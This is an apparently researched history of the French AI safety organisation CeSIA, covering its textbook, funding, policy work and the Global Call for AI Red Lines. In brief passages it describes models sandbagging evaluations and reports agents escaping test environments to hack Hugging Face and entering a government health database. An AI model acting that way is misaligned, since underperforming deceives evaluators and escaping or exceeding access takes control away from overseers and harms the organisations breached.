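In mid-2023, the staff were turning material from the Turing Seminar, which they taught, into a textbook so that university groups elsewhere could run similar courses. It became the AI Safety Atlas, by Markov Grey, Segerie and others, and is the staff's largest piece of writing. Segerie, its scientific director, puts its readership at more than 1,000 students worldwide, without separating those who read one chapter from those who used it for a whole course.

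Grey and Segerie conceived the book as a set of literature reviews, and in 2025 they released two reviews as papers. The first, *[Paper] Safety by Measurement*, describes itself as the book's fifth chapter and covers how to test AI systems for danger. It distinguishes what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, what it tends to do by default, and whether safety measures would still hold if the model tried to get around them. A model might do badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failed test does not prove that the ability is absent. Grey and Segerie also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

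The second review, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), sorts the dangers of AI into three groups by cause: people misusing AI on purpose, AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values, and gradual damage to society as people hand over more decisions to AI. It covers harms to individual users today as well as threats to humanity's survival, a wider range than the existential risks that EffiSciences stressed to its funders.

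Neither review reports new experiments, but they are useful if other people teach from them or build on them. The first shows early signs of this. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, two 2026 papers on how to evaluate AI, cite it.

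## The creation of CeSIA and its work since 2024

By 2025, when the two reviews came out, the EffiSciences AI safety unit behind the AI Safety Atlas had become CeSIA (pronounced "seez-ya"). It had also begun pressing governments to adopt particular rules, work that EffiSciences had meant to leave to others.

### From unit to organisation

In their 2023 review, Dana and colleagues also set out plans for the coming year. Besides internships and a Paris laboratory, they wanted public institutions to create research posts in AI safety. They planned training days on AI governance and hoped to reach political science students. French media had begun to cover AI regularly, and the unit thought it was well placed to comment because no one else in France had taught a university course on AI risk. Its interest in governance was mostly in technical questions, such as how to forecast AI progress or design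 safety benchmarks.

The plan to leave concrete measures to other organisations lasted about a year. In its launch post in late 2024, CeSIA argued that even good technical solutions would stall if politicians and the public did not understand the problem. France had also become a more important place to make this case, because several leading AI companies had offices there, the government had expressed strong reservations about the European Union's AI Act during the negotiations, and Paris was to host the next international AI summit in February 2025. Ministries would probably also find it easier to work with a body devoted to AI than with a student association that also covered epidemics and the climate.

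CeSIA dates its creation to March 2024 in its launch post and to May 2024 in a funding appeal on Manifund. Neither is the date of its legal creation. When a potential donor asked how to give, Florent Berthet pointed to EffiSciences' donation page and explained that EffiSciences was CeSIA's legal structure until CeSIA could register as its own non-profit.

It is unclear when CeSIA registered. It called itself a non-profit in its newsletter *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, written after the European Commission had announced plans to loosen its AI rules. By February 2026, it was calling itself an "independent think-tank" in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. It had probably registered by then, but an organisation can use either description without registering.

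Three of the five people named in the funding appeal came from EffiSciences. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie became executive director. Berthet, until then director of EffiSciences, took charge of operations, and Manuel Bimich, an early member of the AI unit, of strategy. Alexandre Variengien joined as head of research after an internship at Redwood Research and a master's thesis at the AI safety company Conjecture. He was also second author of a well-known interpretability paper that traced how a small language model completes one type of sentence. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became part-time scientific director.

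EffiSciences therefore lost both its director and the head of its largest programme. Its known work since then is mostly on biological risks, including the autumn 2024 seminar and the 2025 bootcamp. But the two organisations stayed close. CeSIA's first advisers included Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, and its board included Jonathan Claybrough, from the old AI unit.

### Too many jobs for a small team?

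CeSIA budgeted about $338,000 for its first twelve months: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses. The salary budget covered the equivalent of six full-time staff at about $35,000 each, which is very little for people expected to brief ministries and publish research. CeSIA had already raised $150,000.

The money was to cover advocacy, technical research and field-building. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked under the appeal why such a small, new organisation was trying to do three very different things at once, and how worried it was about being spread too thin.

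Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work, but he thought it was worth trying several approaches for now to find out which had the most effect. He also argued that the approaches helped each other, because teaching brought in volunteers, of whom CeSIA had more than 15, and the BELLS benchmark, which needed only a few people, gave public institutions a reason to talk to CeSIA.

The rest of his reply supports Nanda's worry. CeSIA had not yet started on policy advocacy as such, and was still recruiting someone to do it. Three or four volunteers and one person working about half-time handled public awareness. By the time of its launch post, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, but it listed four areas of work instead of three, and again said it might narrow them later.

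In early 2026, according to Segerie, CeSIA had a team of seven working on three policy tracks: French AI governance and the G7, the implementation of the EU's AI Act, and an international agreement on "red lines" for AI. Teaching and research continued, but they no longer defined the organisation. In May 2026 CeSIA advertised three non-research posts, for a head of communications, a head of policy analysis and an operations manager. In the advertisement, titled *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA said its goal for the next 18 months was to build the capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones.

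CeSIA's team of seven is still small for work in Paris, Brussels and at the United Nations. CeSIA justifies attempting all three by France's position, since France held the G7 presidency in 2026, has strong influence over EU regulation and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The same contacts in Paris could therefore be useful in all three. This is a better answer to Nanda than Berthet's original one, but the strategy makes CeSIA depend heavily on the French government's goodwill.

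CeSIA's early funders included Longview Philanthropy in Britain, Effektiv Spenden in Germany, the American Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new Swedish foundation. In December 2025 Longview recommended a grant of $1 million a year for two years, with each year's funding about three times CeSIA's first-year budget. CeSIA had not received any of this money when it published *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, an appeal for at least $150,000 to continue its diplomatic work in the meantime. Nine days before the appeal closed, it had received no pledges.

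### The French public and the Paris summit

CeSIA's public work began with an op-ed in a major French newspaper, supported by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the urgent need for red lines that AI must not cross. CeSIA also advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA calculated that this was almost 10% of French YouTube users, but the views can include repeat viewings and French speakers in other countries. The audience was still far larger than the 700 students EffiSciences counted in its first year.

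It is harder to tell whether such videos change anyone's mind. In spring 2026 CeSIA commissioned an OpinionWay poll of French people about AI. Only 8% wanted to speed up its development, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it. About 62% thought AI should put safety, rights and ethics first, against 21% for performance and innovation. In its newsletter *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, CeSIA presented everyone as united against faster AI development. That goes too far, since half the respondents chose neither speeding up nor a sharp slowdown or pause. A single poll also cannot show whether opinion has changed or whether CeSIA influenced it.

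The Paris summit of February 2025 is the best test of CeSIA's influence in France, because it put so much work into the event. CeSIA held round tables with companies such as Mistral AI and with France's data protection, cybersecurity and metrology agencies. It helped organise a symposium where Bengio and Stuart Russell spoke. It also responded to the summit's expert consultation, and the final report cited its response 11 times.

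The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management" in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. At the previous summit, in Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the Paris programme included no follow-up. The French hosts instead played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. A year later, CeSIA was similarly critical, saying that President Macron had promised that France and Europe would accelerate and that governments had made no significant progress on coordinating their response to the risks. Eleven citations show that the consultation's organisers read CeSIA's submission, but it had no visible effect on what the government did.

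CeSIA also advised the government on a national body to evaluate AI systems, and had close links with the metrology laboratory that was to help set it up. France launched such a body, INESIA, in January 2025. CeSIA's advice may have shaped it, but France had plenty of other reasons to create one, since Britain had founded its own institute in 2023 and other countries had followed.

### European rules and research for governments

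CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose AI into practical steps for companies. Segerie writes that the final draft includes CeSIA's recommendations word for word. Readers could check this by comparing the texts, but Segerie does not identify the passages.

The Code also requires companies to define how much risk they will accept, but it lets each one choose its own limit. This is the issue CeSIA cares about most. In its appeal, CeSIA compared companies' rules on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold was a twofold acceleration and OpenAI's was fivefold. If AI tripled the pace of research, only Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, putting the more cautious company at a disadvantage. CeSIA wants companies to agree on common thresholds that regulators can then enforce. It held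 a pilot workshop on this in October 2024 and another in London in March 2026, with staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither workshop is known to have produced a common threshold.

Meanwhile, other parts of the EU's rules were getting weaker. CeSIA complained that the Commission's plans would let AI providers exempt their own systems from some requirements. By May 2026, a French-backed regulation was on course to delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by almost two years.

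According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA has a contract with the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI, to help evaluate the risk that AI systems manipulate people in harmful ways. The work runs from 2026 to 2028 and also involves Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. CeSIA's part focuses on risk modelling, working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm and how likely each route is. The contract is firmer evidence of CeSIA's standing in Brussels than talks or newsletters, because an outside body had to choose it for the work. It also puts CeSIA in the awkward position of assessing risks for a regulator that it is lobbying to be stricter, so its results will have to be open enough for others to check.

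In July 2026 CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings governments and others together on global problems, published *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI*, a white paper on AI and cyberattacks. They had consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, starting with a round table in Paris that February. The paper argues that independent researchers cannot warn governments in time because their work lacks proper funding. AI safety donors seldom pay for cybersecurity, and public cybersecurity programmes rarely cover advanced AI.

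The researchers they consulted described several obstacles. AI safety researchers try to anticipate abilities that models do not yet have, while cybersecurity specialists reason from attacks that have already happened, so the two groups can judge the same development very differently. Independent researchers also depend on AI companies for access to models. And because models do better on cyber tasks when testers use more computing power, a poorly funded team is likely to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

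This last point is especially useful for policymakers, who might otherwise take a reassuring test result at face value. But CeSIA has an interest in the paper's conclusion, since it does this kind of research and depends on this kind of grant. Three of its funders appear on the paper's map of donors. The authors planned a joint research roadmap and promised first results for the Paris Peace Forum's meeting in November 2026. It is too early to say whether the paper has affected funding. The largest change they report, a $100 million programme from the American Hewlett Foundation, dates from the same month as the paper, so it can hardly be a result of it.

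### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA is best known internationally for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie initiated. CeSIA launched the call on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines (bans on things too dangerous to allow under any circumstances), with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

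The organisers left the choice of bans to scientists and diplomats, but they gave examples. States could ban certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or using it for mass surveillance. They could also ban AI systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, or that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them. The organisers suggested enforcing the bans through a treaty, national laws and an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

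More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, also signed, as did several leading Chinese academics.

CeSIA has sometimes overstated the seniority of the campaign's signatories. In its May 2026 job advertisement, it mentioned 11 former heads of state, but the campaign's website lists 11 "former heads of state and ministers". The signatories on the site include three former presidents (Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Francisco Sagasti of Peru) and one former prime minister (Enrico Letta of Italy), and most of the rest were ministers.

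The coalition is still impressive, though it is broad partly because the request lacks details. People who would disagree about where to draw a line on self-improving AI can all sign a request for lines. Governments have to settle those details.

In its fundraising appeal, CeSIA set out a calendar for 2026, with a G7 statement in June and a UN resolution in September, and defined seven levels of success. The lowest was to document and share its own work. The third was to get common risk thresholds onto the agenda of major international meetings or have AI companies sign a joint statement. The highest was a UN resolution starting negotiations by the end of the year.

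The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the first big meeting, the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 delegations attended, and CeSIA held a workshop there with officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere. But CeSIA summed up the summit's final declaration as "zero constraint".

The idea of red lines gained more support at the UN. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres named them as one of four priorities at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for internationally agreed red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). France, which CeSIA had called the "ideal champion state" for red lines less than a year before, then used its presidency of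 the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on the most advanced AI models on 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

CeSIA deserves little of the credit for that meeting. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. After these incidents, governments would have wanted to talk about AI safety even without an open letter. The campaign probably gave officials a ready-made phrase and a list of respected people who supported it.

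The United States remains the biggest obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which suggests that limited cooperation is possible, but the deal covers only two governments and falls far short of a treaty with inspectors.

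By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres was still asking states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they did, the framework would arrive up to a year after the campaign's deadline. On CeSIA's scale, the campaign has reached roughly the third of seven levels.

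### AI ethics and AI safety in France

The campaign also tested CeSIA's approach to the older rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fake images. Many think that talk of machines escaping human control draws attention and money away from those harms and flatters AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. People in AI safety usually reply that some disasters would be irreversible, so society must study them before they happen.

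In 2023 Dana and colleagues considered the two fields complementary and hoped that French academics would adapt their research to include safety. A year later CeSIA was more worried, as it saw "sparks" of the division in France and listed a polarised public debate among the risks to its project. Its remedy was to invite people from both camps to the same round tables and panels. Most of what is known about the French dispute comes from CeSIA and EffiSciences, and their critics do not seem to have singled out either organisation.

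The Global Call went further than a round table, because people from both fields had to agree on a text. It mentions mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics and loss of control. Its signatories include Kate Crawford, known for her work on the labour and natural resources that AI consumes, and Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor who has long worked on the ethics of AI and robots. In December 2026, Devillers warned of "major risks" without safeguards in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, an interview presented by Jourdin (2026) on the French Senate's television channel. The French public does not seem to treat the two kinds of risk as competing concerns either. In the OpinionWay poll, people worried about present harms such as scams and deepfakes, while 78% also feared that AI could help design chemical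 or biological weapons and 75% feared losing control of some systems.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* never mentions extinction, the danger that brought many people into AI safety. One reader of the announcement on LessWrong was disappointed by this, while another thought that extinction was perhaps too vague for such a text. Segerie replied that the organisers had hesitated for a long time and left it out on purpose, because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they saw as the step before most of the worst outcomes.

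This was a sensible compromise for a petition, but it may not have ended the rivalry, because signing a text takes a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to sharing grants, students or university posts. French ethics researchers have shown little sign so far of changing what they study.
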